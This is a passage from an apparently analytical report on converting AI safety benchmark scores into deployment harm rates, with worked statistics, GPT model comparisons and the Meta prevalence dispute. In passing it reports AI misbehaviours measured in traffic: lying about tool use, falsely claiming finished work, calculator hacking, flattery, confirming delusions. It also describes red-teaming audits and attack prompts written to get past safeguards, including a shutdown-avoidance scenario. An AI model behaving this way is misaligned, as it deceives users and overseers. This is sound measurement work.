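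Some matches also depend on when OpenAI ran the test. In the scores that Williams and colleagues used, GPT-5.2 fails on 2.1% of hate conversations and GPT-5.4 on 5.7%, which agrees with the rise in production. In its later system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI gives GPT-5.2 a failure rate of 7.3% and leaves GPT-5.4's at 5.7%, so GPT-5.4 now looks safer. The same happened with sexual content involving minors, where GPT-5.2's failure rate went from 0.9% to 5.2% and GPT-5.4's stayed at 3.4%. With the newer scores, both matches become reversals. OpenAI warns in its system cards that scores for older models come from their latest versions and that results vary somewhat between runs.

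A test score can also change depending on how the judge labels responses. GPT-5.5 first appeared to be much worse than GPT-5.4 on hate, with a failure rate of 13.2%. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text containing forbidden material, and its policies allow such translations.

Even a perfect record on direction would not guarantee the right ranking, because errors in size accumulate over several updates. Hate shows this well. Using the scores from Williams and colleagues, the test set matched the direction of production in all three updates:

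| Hate | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production, per 100,000 | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Challenging Prompts failures | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4 looks safer than GPT-5 on the test, where it failed half as often, but less safe in production, where it failed more than three times as often. The two models' samples began seven months apart, so changes in users may account for part of this.

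The GPT-5.6 system card includes a more recent disagreement between test results and expected behavior in ordinary traffic, although the traffic results are forecasts, not production measurements. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate for sexual content on Challenging Prompts fell slightly, from 5.6% to 5.2%, but OpenAI's simulation predicted that failures would become more common in ordinary traffic. For gore, the failure rate on the test rose from 20.0% to 29.2%, while the simulation showed no significant change.

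OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how selecting on past failures can favour newer models. Its fixed set of attack prompts was written by attacker models instructed to get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI calls their low scores "expected" because the prompts were written to target earlier models. A held-out attacker wrote half the prompts to check whether Astra had merely learned to resist the attacks in its training data, but this does not remove the older models' disadvantage.

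### Broad rankings that agree

Sheahan and Carroll compared a ranking based on ordinary conversations with one based on deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour and found them nearly identical. If reversals were common at every level, the two rankings would look very different.

For ordinary conversations, 15 models from four companies answered 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each response contained any behaviour it considered misaligned, without being given a list of faults to look for.

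The other ranking, published in Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), came from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits. In each audit, an agent gets a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or an imminent shutdown that the model can prevent only if humans come to harm. The agent tries to make the model misbehave, and a separate model judges the resulting conversation. Leike calls the method "very imperfect" but the best measure of alignment available.

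Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models were in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names in the Petri ranking from their release dates.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and do not know which is right. The first is that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour, which also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. The second is that Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults, such as inventing facts, complying too readily or following instructions poorly. In that case, both tests measure general quality, and their agreement reveals little about rare, serious failures.

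The rapid improvement of models during 2025 is another, simpler reason to expect agreement. Leike reports large gains between Anthropic's releases in May, September and November. When a set of models spans that much progress, almost any reasonable test will rank the newer ones higher. Models of similar age and quality are harder to compare, because a small trade-off between h and b could decide their order.

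Bias in the judge seems a smaller but not negligible worry. When Sheahan and Carroll replaced the judge with OpenAI's older o3, only five of 105 pairs changed order. But both judges are OpenAI models, so this check can't rule out a shared bias toward OpenAI's way of answering.

Agreement was much weaker for individual kinds of misbehaviour. The same researchers ranked five OpenAI models by how often each of 18 behaviours occurred in WildChat and again by how often it occurred in production. The average rank correlation was 0.57. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in production 63.9% of the time.

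This result provides a baseline for the Challenging Prompts result. Nobody selected the WildChat sample for harmful intent or past failure, yet its results still pointed to the wrong model in more than a third of comparisons. Challenging Prompts matched production in 59% of cases, over a somewhat different set of behaviours. Much of the disagreement between a test set and real traffic may therefore come from small differences between models, noisy measurements and changes in users, and would remain even if testers stopped selecting hard requests.

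### Scores that mix different tests

Many safety leaderboards average several tests into one score, and the mix of tests can change the ranking in the same way that q does. For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new harmful prompts, partly from a database of real AI incidents, and tested 24 models on them. They compared the results with the models' ranks on aiXamine, whose safety score averages nine existing tests.

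Seven of the nine tests measure whether a model refuses harmful prompts. The other two use automated classifiers to check whether its output contains harmful language. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the full nine-test score, τ was −0.016, so the rankings put about half the pairs in the same order, as expected by chance. For the seven refusal tests alone, τ was 0.670, so about five pairs in six were in the same order.

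Two of the nine tests can have this much influence because an average ranks models mainly by the tests on which they differ most. Most of the models refused nearly everything on the older refusal tests, so their scores there differed little. On one of the output tests, the Qwen 3.5 models scored only about 42%. Falling 50 points behind on one test lowers a nine-test average by 5.6 points, which is a lot when all the averages lie within about 14 points of each other. Likewise, the order of two models by unconditional rate depends on whether q·h or (1 − q)·b differs more between them.

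Deniz and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models scored badly because they refuse so often that the classifiers have little text to flag. This is puzzling, since a refusal contains nothing harmful and should pass.

The collapse also depends heavily on the five Qwen 3.5 models, which have the five lowest aiXamine safety scores but all rank in the top six on the new prompts. For a group of ten non-Qwen models, τ for the mixed score was 0.467. The ranks of individual models are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's tables list two different safety rates for Gemma-3-27B, 85.5% and 13.5%.

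A second leaderboard, HELM Safety, gives a milder result. Its average includes XSTest, which Deniz and colleagues classify as a test of over-refusal. Models that did well on XSTest tended to do badly on the new harmful prompts (τ = −0.511), but HELM Safety's average still agreed fairly well with the new ranking (τ = 0.600). Mixing different tests can, but doesn't always, erase the agreement between two rankings.

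Rewording the judge's instructions can also change the rankings, even when the requests and responses stay the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) applied 12 wordings of a judge's instructions to one set of responses from six models. The average τ between the rankings was 0.89, so about one pair of models in 18 changed places. DeepSeek was reliably the least safe and MiniMax the safest, while the models in the middle swapped positions. A reversal between two closely matched models is therefore weak evidence that the denominator made the difference, unless the same judge, with the same instructions, produced both rates.

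## Can a benchmark score be converted into a deployment rate?

A benchmark score can be converted into a deployment rate only roughly, and only with information from outside the benchmark. A score on harmful requests estimates h, but the unconditional rate u also depends on how common such requests are (q) and how often benign requests lead to harmful output (b). Researchers have tried to get the missing information from public conversations, earlier models' production rates, and separate samples of risky and ordinary traffic.

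### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

The simplest conversion is the weighting by prevalence that Yu and colleagues recommend for each category of request:

**estimated rate = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence**

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a set of risky requests in categories taken from regulations and company policies. The prevalences come from WildChat. The table restates their results per 100,000 requests and adds a recalculation from the same inputs.

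| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 120 | 901 |

The last two results in the main table do not follow from the inputs. The formula gives about 0.0015 for violence, but the table lists 0.0115. For sexual content it gives about 0.009, but the table lists 0.0012. The paper's appendix lists refusal rates of 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence, so the main table probably has both the refusal rates and the results for these two categories swapped. With the appendix's refusal rates, the formula gives 1,150 per 100,000 for sexual content and 120 per 100,000 for violence.

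The main point still holds after the correction. Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate on sexual content is about nine times its failure rate on self-harm, but the estimated rate of such failures in traffic is about 1,000 times as high, because sexual requests are much more common.

Weighting can change which model looks safer when the categories are added together, but not within a single category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. Claude 3 Opus refused more requests than Llama 3 8B on self-harm, hate and violence, and its average refusal rate over the four categories was higher. But it refused only 68.8% of the requests for sexual content, compared with Llama's 80.2%. After weighting, the failure rates for the four categories add up to about 2,000 per 100,000 for Opus and 1,370 for Llama.

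The order of the two models depends on who used WildChat. Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 5.93% of WildChat's turns for sexual content but only 0.08% of turns in ShareGPT, another collection of ChatGPT conversations, and they warn that WildChat may over-represent toxic material. If we use ShareGPT's figure for sexual content alone, the totals fall to about 175 for Opus and 209 for Llama, and Opus looks safer again.

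The formula also treats every response short of a full refusal as harmful, which raises the estimate. AIR-Bench's refusal rate includes only responses with the top score, so an evasive half-answer and complete instructions both count as failures.

The formula also assumes that real requests are as hard to handle as the test requests. This is doubtful because the prevalences count turns that a moderation classifier flagged, whatever the user intended. A flagged turn could be a love scene that the model is allowed to write. The formula still gives all of these turns the failure rate measured on requests written to be risky, so its estimate could be too high or too low.

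Setting b to zero also lowers the formula's estimate, as does using a test that has become too easy. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), the benchmark's successor, GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for adult content, where 1 means a refusal. A score with no failures converts to a rate of zero at any prevalence. If the score was rounded up from 0.995, WildChat's prevalence gives a rate of at most 30 per 100,000. In OpenAI's own simulation of ordinary traffic, GPT-5.5's rate of disallowed sexual content was about 50 per 100,000. The policies and judges differ, so the gap may not be entirely due to error in the conversion.

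Yu and colleagues say their results illustrate how much prevalence matters and are not precise estimates of risk. They also apply similar arithmetic to benign requests, using a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about a suicide attempt that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the benchmark's threshold for a good response 12.5% of the time. They estimated 46,200 such conversations a month for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. Both estimates depend on an assumption about how often teenagers ask for this kind of advice.

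### Fitting test scores to past production rates

A developer can avoid some of these assumptions by learning the conversion from earlier models. Williams and colleagues did this for Challenging Prompts, the set of conversations that OpenAI selected for past failures. In each of nine categories, they had a test failure rate, x, and a production rate, r, for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

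**log r = α·log x + β**

If α is 1, the production rate doubles when the test failure rate doubles, and if α is 0, the test score doesn't help predict the production rate. Since zero has no logarithm, they added half a failure to every count. They then predicted GPT-5.4's production rate in each category by putting its test score into that category's equation. The table compares these predictions with simulated deployment and with GPT-5.2's rates, all per 100,000 responses.

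| Category | GPT-5.4, real | Converted test score | Simulation | GPT-5.2, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
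| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 |

The converted scores were less accurate than the simulation in six of the nine categories. A test of the average difference gave p = 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they had corrected an error in the fit after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the converted scores more accurate.

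The last column is stronger evidence against the conversion. Reusing GPT-5.2's production rate, without running any test, gave a closer estimate than the converted score in five of the nine categories.

Each line has only three points, so a single odd result can reverse its slope. For sexual content, the published figures imply an α of about −1, because GPT-5.2 had the best test score of the three earlier models but the worst production rate. GPT-5.4 failed 6.7% of test conversations, compared with 3.9% for GPT-5.2. The equation therefore predicted that the production rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, but it rose to 110.2.

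The other large errors come from scores of zero. GPT-5.4 failed none of the test conversations about non-violent wrongdoing, while the earlier models had failed between 7.7% and 16.3%. Even with half a failure added, its score was far below theirs, and the predicted rate was a sixteenth of the real one. For extremism, none of the earlier models had failed a test conversation either, so their scores could not be used to estimate how the deployment rate changes with the score.

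A longer series of models might give better lines, but the method requires production rates for every earlier model. A developer that has those rates can usually run a simulation instead.

### Sampling risky and ordinary requests separately

Converting a benchmark score into a deployment rate is much more reliable if the test requests come from real traffic. The tester can then oversample risky requests and correct for the oversampling, as in the earlier example with risky responses. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of language models for code, gives the standard stratified estimator, which weights each group's failure rate by its share of the traffic. With two groups, one harmful and one benign, this estimator is the formula for u.

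Suppose a classifier flags 0.5% of requests as risky. A tester samples 10,000 requests from the flagged group and 10,000 from the rest, and runs each through a new model once.

| Group | Share of traffic | Requests tested | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to u, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.5% | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 20.0 |
| Not flagged | 99.5% | 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% | 19.9 |

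Pooling the results gives 402 failures in 20,000 requests, or 2%. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives about 40 per 100,000. The pooled rate is about 50 times too high because half the test requests came from a group that makes up only 0.5% of traffic.

Half of that rate comes from two failures in the unflagged group. With one failure there, the estimate would have been 30 per 100,000, and with three it would have been 50. For two observed rare events, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the true value of u could plausibly be between about 22 and 92 per 100,000. The 400 failures in the flagged group add only about 2 per 100,000 of uncertainty in either direction.

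In this example, the extra testing of flagged requests does not improve the precision of u. A plain random sample of 20,000 requests would contain about eight failures and have the same standard error, about 14 per 100,000. Testing about 1,300 flagged requests and 18,700 others would reduce the standard error to about 11. Heavy sampling of the risky group improves precision more when that group contains most of the harm, and here it contains only half.

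More elaborate designs choose the groups during sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that uses early failures to decide where to sample next, then reweights the results. The method still draws some cases from the original distribution, which limits how much any single failure can count in the final estimate.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Sheahan and Carroll tested how accurately outsiders can estimate production rates from public conversations. They had five OpenAI models write a new final response in each of about 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. A GPT-5 judge labelled the responses for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with estimates from production.

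The WildChat estimates were typically within a factor of about three of the production rates, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Recent production conversations are a better source. When Williams and colleagues compared the two sources on three of the models, the average error was a factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat.

With an error of this size, an outsider can still distinguish a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses from one that occurs 300 times, but the error is too large for comparing successive models. GPT-5.4's production rate for help with violent wrongdoing was 15.9 per 100,000, and a factor of three on either side gives a range of about 5 to 48. The production rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 fall within that range.

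WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when people used chatbots mostly for short exchanges. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% contained only a greeting. The estimates were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others.

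That multiple cannot be on the same scale as the typical factor of three, because if six of the 19 categories were off by a factor of 37, far more than 5% of the estimates would have missed by more than a factor of 11. The direction of the difference is more certain than its size, since a second measure of error also showed a significant gap. One agentic failure, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, did transfer well, appearing in WildChat at about the same rate as in production.

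When Sheahan and Carroll hid the models' reasoning from their judge, to match what outsiders can see, the average error for misbehaviour such as dishonesty grew only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

These results cover only OpenAI's models, and WildChat's users were also talking to OpenAI's models, so WildChat may represent another company's traffic less well. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot services, the average toxicity score was 0.041 for Claude conversations, 0.015 for ChatGPT and 0.009 for Perplexity, on one classifier's scale from 0 to 1. A prevalence measured on one service could therefore be several times too high or too low for another.

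### Harms too rare to observe

None of these methods can usefully estimate the rate of a failure that never appears in the test. Two groups of researchers have tried to solve this by replacing each pass or fail with a probability. Any request has some chance of producing a harmful output each time someone sends it, even if the model refused the first 100 times. The unconditional rate is the average of these chances over all traffic.

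Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the *elicitation probability* and extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a small test to the riskiest in a much larger deployment. They work in four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every request in the test set.
2. Take the ten highest.
3. Fit a line relating a transformed version of each probability to how rare a request that risky is.
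4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment.

Under the transformation, the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by a constant proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing harmful output and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the pattern holds, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A model could therefore look safe in a test of 1,000 requests and still receive a request in deployment that produces harmful output about once in every 60 attempts.

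In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. With 900 test requests and a simulated deployment of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast the riskiest request, 72% of forecasts across all the test sizes they tried were that accurate. Their method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model, and in a safety test an underestimate is worse than an overestimate.

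Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword specific to each substance. Their forecasts of the highest probability in this experiment were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

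The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones a day would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. The method also assumes that test and real requests come from the same distribution. People who change their approach after each refusal would break that assumption, as would new users with new purposes.

The first step takes the most computation, because measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by repetition takes tens of thousands of responses to a single request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces that number with a method called importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, then sample responses from the altered model. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its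 probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

This method takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary responses would have a 5% chance of containing at least one such failure. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the tests covered only small open models that answer without a separate reasoning stage.

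In the same study, another model reworded each request 25 times without trying to get past the safeguards, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one paraphrase of it. A benchmark with one wording per request could therefore badly misjudge h for the same requests as real users phrase them.

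The researchers then used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was easier than Jones and colleagues' task, since the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first. The split was also random, so most of the original requests probably had paraphrases in both groups.

To turn either kind of estimate into a contribution to u, we still need to know how often people send such requests. The evidence is thinner for rare harms from benign requests. The importance-sampling study estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts in response to harmless questions, but it used only 20 questions for each fault, all chosen because they tended to elicit it. A typical harmless prompt would have produced too few failures to check the estimates against. The researchers leave measuring the rates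 on ordinary prompts to future work.

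## What can a low unconditional rate hide?

The unconditional rate can fall while the number of harmful outputs stays the same or grows, and it doesn't show who receives them or how serious they are. It also leaves out any harm that the policy doesn't define.

### Growth in ordinary traffic

Suppose a service receives 5,000 harmful requests a day, its model responds harmfully to 4% of them, and benign requests never lead to harmful outputs. The model then produces 200 harmful outputs a day. With 1 million benign requests a day, the unconditional rate, u, is about 20 per 100,000. If benign requests grow to 10 million a day and nothing else changes, u falls to about 2 per 100,000, but the model still produces 200 harmful outputs a day.

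Nobody's risk has changed in this example, even though the tenfold fall in u looks like a large safety improvement. People who send harmful requests still get harmful outputs 4% of the time, and everyone else still gets none. The fall could even hide a decline in safety. If h doubled to 8% over the same period, u would still drop from 20 to 4 per 100,000.

When b is above zero, more benign traffic produces more harmful outputs. The table compares b = 0 with b = 0.02%, the value in the first worked example.

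| Benign requests a day | Harmful outputs a day, b = 0 | u per 100,000, b = 0 | Harmful outputs a day, b = 0.02% | u per 100,000, b = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200 | 19.9 | 400 | 39.8 |
| 10 million | 200 | 2.0 | 2,200 | 22.0 |

In the last two columns, u falls by almost half while the number of harmful outputs rises more than fivefold.

A developer can dilute its rate this way without meaning to. If it adds a popular coding assistant to its chat service and publishes one rate for both, the rate will probably fall, much as software conversations lower Claude's overall rate of disempowerment potential. Publishing a separate rate for each product would avoid the problem.

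### Responses, conversations and users

A rate can also look low because of what it counts. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten conversations with a model in a week, and each conversation contains ten responses. 40 of the 100,000 responses are harmful. The table shows two ways the harmful responses could be distributed.

| | Share of responses | Share of conversations | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
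| 40 users receive one each | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| One user receives all 40, in four conversations | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.1% |

The share of responses is the same in both rows, but the share of users differs by a factor of 40. The number of users affected also depends on the period measured, and will usually be higher for a month than for a week.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports estimates, in two units, of how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency or of unusual attachment to the chatbot.

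| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures describe users' messages, not ChatGPT's responses, so none of them is a rate of harmful output. Someone can tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and get a good response. If 2% of the responses to such messages were harmful, they would raise u by 1 harmful output per 100,000 responses.

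The user figures are higher mainly because a user is counted after one matching message in a week, however many other messages that person sends. For psychosis and mania, if the average user sends 35 messages a week, the shares of users and messages imply that affected users send about five messages each, on average, that show signs of the condition. Both shares are rounded, so this estimate is rough.

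The same calculation doesn't work for suicide risk because the two columns use different definitions. Someone who hints at suicidal thoughts without mentioning a plan would count towards the share of messages but not the share of users. If both columns used the narrower definition, the share of messages would be 0.05% or lower, and if both used the wider one, the share of users would be 0.15% or higher.

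A rate as low as 0.15% still means 150,000 people a week in a service with 100 million weekly users. The rows can't be added together because some users show more than one sign. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and that small changes in method can change the figures considerably.

The unit also affects which harms a judge can detect. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), some risks emerge only across separate conversations, and a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. A judge that reads one exchange at a time would mark an answer to such a request as harmless.

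OpenAI addresses this by giving ChatGPT short notes about earlier safety-related messages when a serious risk may be present. In difficult tests spanning several conversations, OpenAI's updates improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. An average over all traffic would therefore barely change whether this improvement were gained or lost.

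### Three measures of one improvement

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model on 3 October 2025 and published three measures of the effect. For mental health, which here means mainly psychosis, mania and delusions, they were:

- a 65% fall in the rate of responses in production traffic that did not fully follow OpenAI's guidelines, compared with the August version of GPT-5;
- a 39% fall in undesired responses to difficult conversations, as rated by clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o;
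- a rise in compliance from 27% to 92% on a hard test set of more than 1,000 conversations, as scored by a model, compared with the August version.

The last result means failures fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%. The table gives the same measures for all three subjects.

| Subject | Fall in production | Fall in clinicians' ratings | Fall in failures on the hard test set |
|---|---|---|---|
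| Mental health | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 94% |

Clinicians saw the model improve most on self-harm and suicide, where the test set showed the least improvement.

One reason is that the two figures use different earlier models as baselines. If the measures were otherwise the same, a 65% fall from the August GPT-5 and a 39% fall from GPT-4o would imply that the August GPT-5 failed about 1.7 times as often as GPT-4o. That is possible, but the conversations and the judges also differed, so the figures do not establish it.

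The mix of conversations also matters. In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 conversations about mental health, 100 are as hard as those in the test set. Failures fall from 73 to 8 in the hard conversations and from 99 to 52 in the other 9,900, so the total falls from 172 to 60, a 65% drop. The production figure and the test score would both be right, even though failures in the typical conversations fell by only 47%.

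The test set probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and such sets can favour newer models. It reports that failures fell by 90% on the new mental health set and 95% on the new emotional reliance set, compared with at most 58% on the 11 older sets. Some of that difference should be real, because the update targeted mental health and emotional reliance.

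Inconsistent ratings could have made the improvement that clinicians found look smaller than it was. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71–77% of responses. If each clinician mislabelled 15% of responses at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time. At that error rate, a true fall in failures from 40% to 10% would look like a fall from 43% to 22%, which is a reduction of 49% instead of 75%.

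None of this gives the unconditional rate. Even the production figure for mental health covers only challenging conversations on that subject, and OpenAI published how much the rate fell but not the rate before or after.

### Risk concentrated in a few users

In the example where one of the 1,000 users receives all 40 harmful outputs, u is 0.04%, but 40% of the responses that user receives are harmful. A service could have this pattern if a small group of users often raises a subject that the model handles badly.

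A low unconditional rate doesn't rule out a high risk for the people who most need a good answer. In Williams and colleagues' data, the judge flagged 5.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5 responses for self-harm, while OpenAI reported signs of suicidal ideation or intent in 50 of every 100,000 messages. If every flagged response answered one of those messages, about one in nine of the messages got a harmful response. The true figure could be quite different, because the two studies used different definitions and Williams and colleagues found only about 11 such responses.

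Social media provides a documented case. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in 2017. Fortune (2022) reported from the inquest that about 13% of the images saved on her Instagram account in her last six months (2,100 of 16,300) were linked to depression and suicide. This is not the share of all the images she viewed, because saved images are not a sample of everything she saw. Still, one account with such a history would not visibly change an average over all users' views.

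A Meta executive told the inquest that Russell had viewed "some content that violated our policies". Any other images that complied with the policies would add nothing to Meta's prevalence figures, however often she saw them.

### Harms outside the policy

Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta's narrow definition of prevalence misses most of the distress its products cause. His main evidence was a 2021 survey of Instagram users, in which 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days.

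Prevalence figures are usually far lower than the share of users who report seeing harmful content. According to Social Media Today, a complaint filed for 33 US states contrasted two such figures. Meta had reported that hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views, while 19.3% of Instagram users in an internal survey said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination.

The size of that gap is weak evidence against the prevalence figure, because one figure counts views and the other counts people. If one view in 1,000 contains hate speech, someone who views 210 posts has a 19% chance of seeing at least one such post. Both figures could therefore be accurate even if users and Meta defined hate speech the same way.

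Bejar's better evidence is about the content itself. He testified that before 2015, Facebook knew that well over 90% of the issues users reported did not technically violate its policies. In half of the cases that teenagers described as most intense, the content looked benign to outside observers. *Former Facebook contractor who emailed Zuckerberg about child safety concerns briefs Congress* (Ortutay, 2023) quotes an example from Bejar's email to Meta's chief executive. When his 16-year-old daughter posted about cars, someone commented, "Get back to the kitchen." The comment deeply upset her but was far from breaking any rule.

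Meta (2024) describes the survey in internal slides that became a court exhibit. Each respondent answered questions about five issues chosen at random from a list of 22, and 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five in the previous week. Bejar cited this as the share of users with a negative experience, but it is not a rate of serious harm, because the list includes seeing too many ads and having the app freeze.

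Some of the early figures were also too high. Bejar wrote in his email that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances, but the research team later revised this to 13%. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) reports that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a March 2025 deposition.

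Meta responded to Bejar's testimony by saying that such surveys are one part of its safety work and had led to features such as warnings about hurtful comments. It also limits the spread of some "borderline" posts that break no rule. These measures may reduce harm, but prevalence would not reflect any reduction in harm from permitted posts.

Some harms are hard to define well enough to count. When Meta first published the prevalence of bullying, Davis and Bhattacharyya wrote in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) that bullying was one of the most complex problems to address because context is critical. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it could not give a prevalence for misinformation as it does for content that breaks its rules.

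The dispute between Meta and the states ended without a ruling on which measure is right. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17.1 billion and denied the allegations. An independent auditor will check whether Meta carries out the settlement, but the public will probably not see the data. Bejar responded that someone other than Meta must measure the harm young people experience.

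Chatbot developers face the same problem with definitions. OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests only in October 2025. On the first versions of those test sets, which were deliberately hard, the August version of GPT-5 failed in about half of the conversations about emotional reliance and nearly three-quarters of those about mental health. OpenAI's earlier standard tests would not have shown these failures.

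Surveys of chatbot users would fill only part of the gap, because users may be pleased with a conversation in which a model confirmed their delusions, as the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest.

### One response can outweigh thousands

An unconditional rate normally counts minor and serious harmful outputs equally. Suppose model E produces 40 minor harmful outputs per 100,000 responses and no serious ones, while model F produces 10 minor ones and 0.1 serious ones. F's unconditional rate is 10.1 per 100,000, about a quarter of E's. But if a serious output is as bad as 1,000 minor ones, F's harm per 100,000 responses is equivalent to 110 minor outputs, compared with 40 for E.

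Models E and F rank as equally safe when one serious output counts as much as 300 minor ones. F ranks as safer at any lower weight, and E at any higher one. People can reasonably disagree about the right weight, especially when the minor harm is an insult and the serious one is help with a weapon. F also produces a serious output only once in a million responses, which is too rare for an ordinary random sample to measure reliably.

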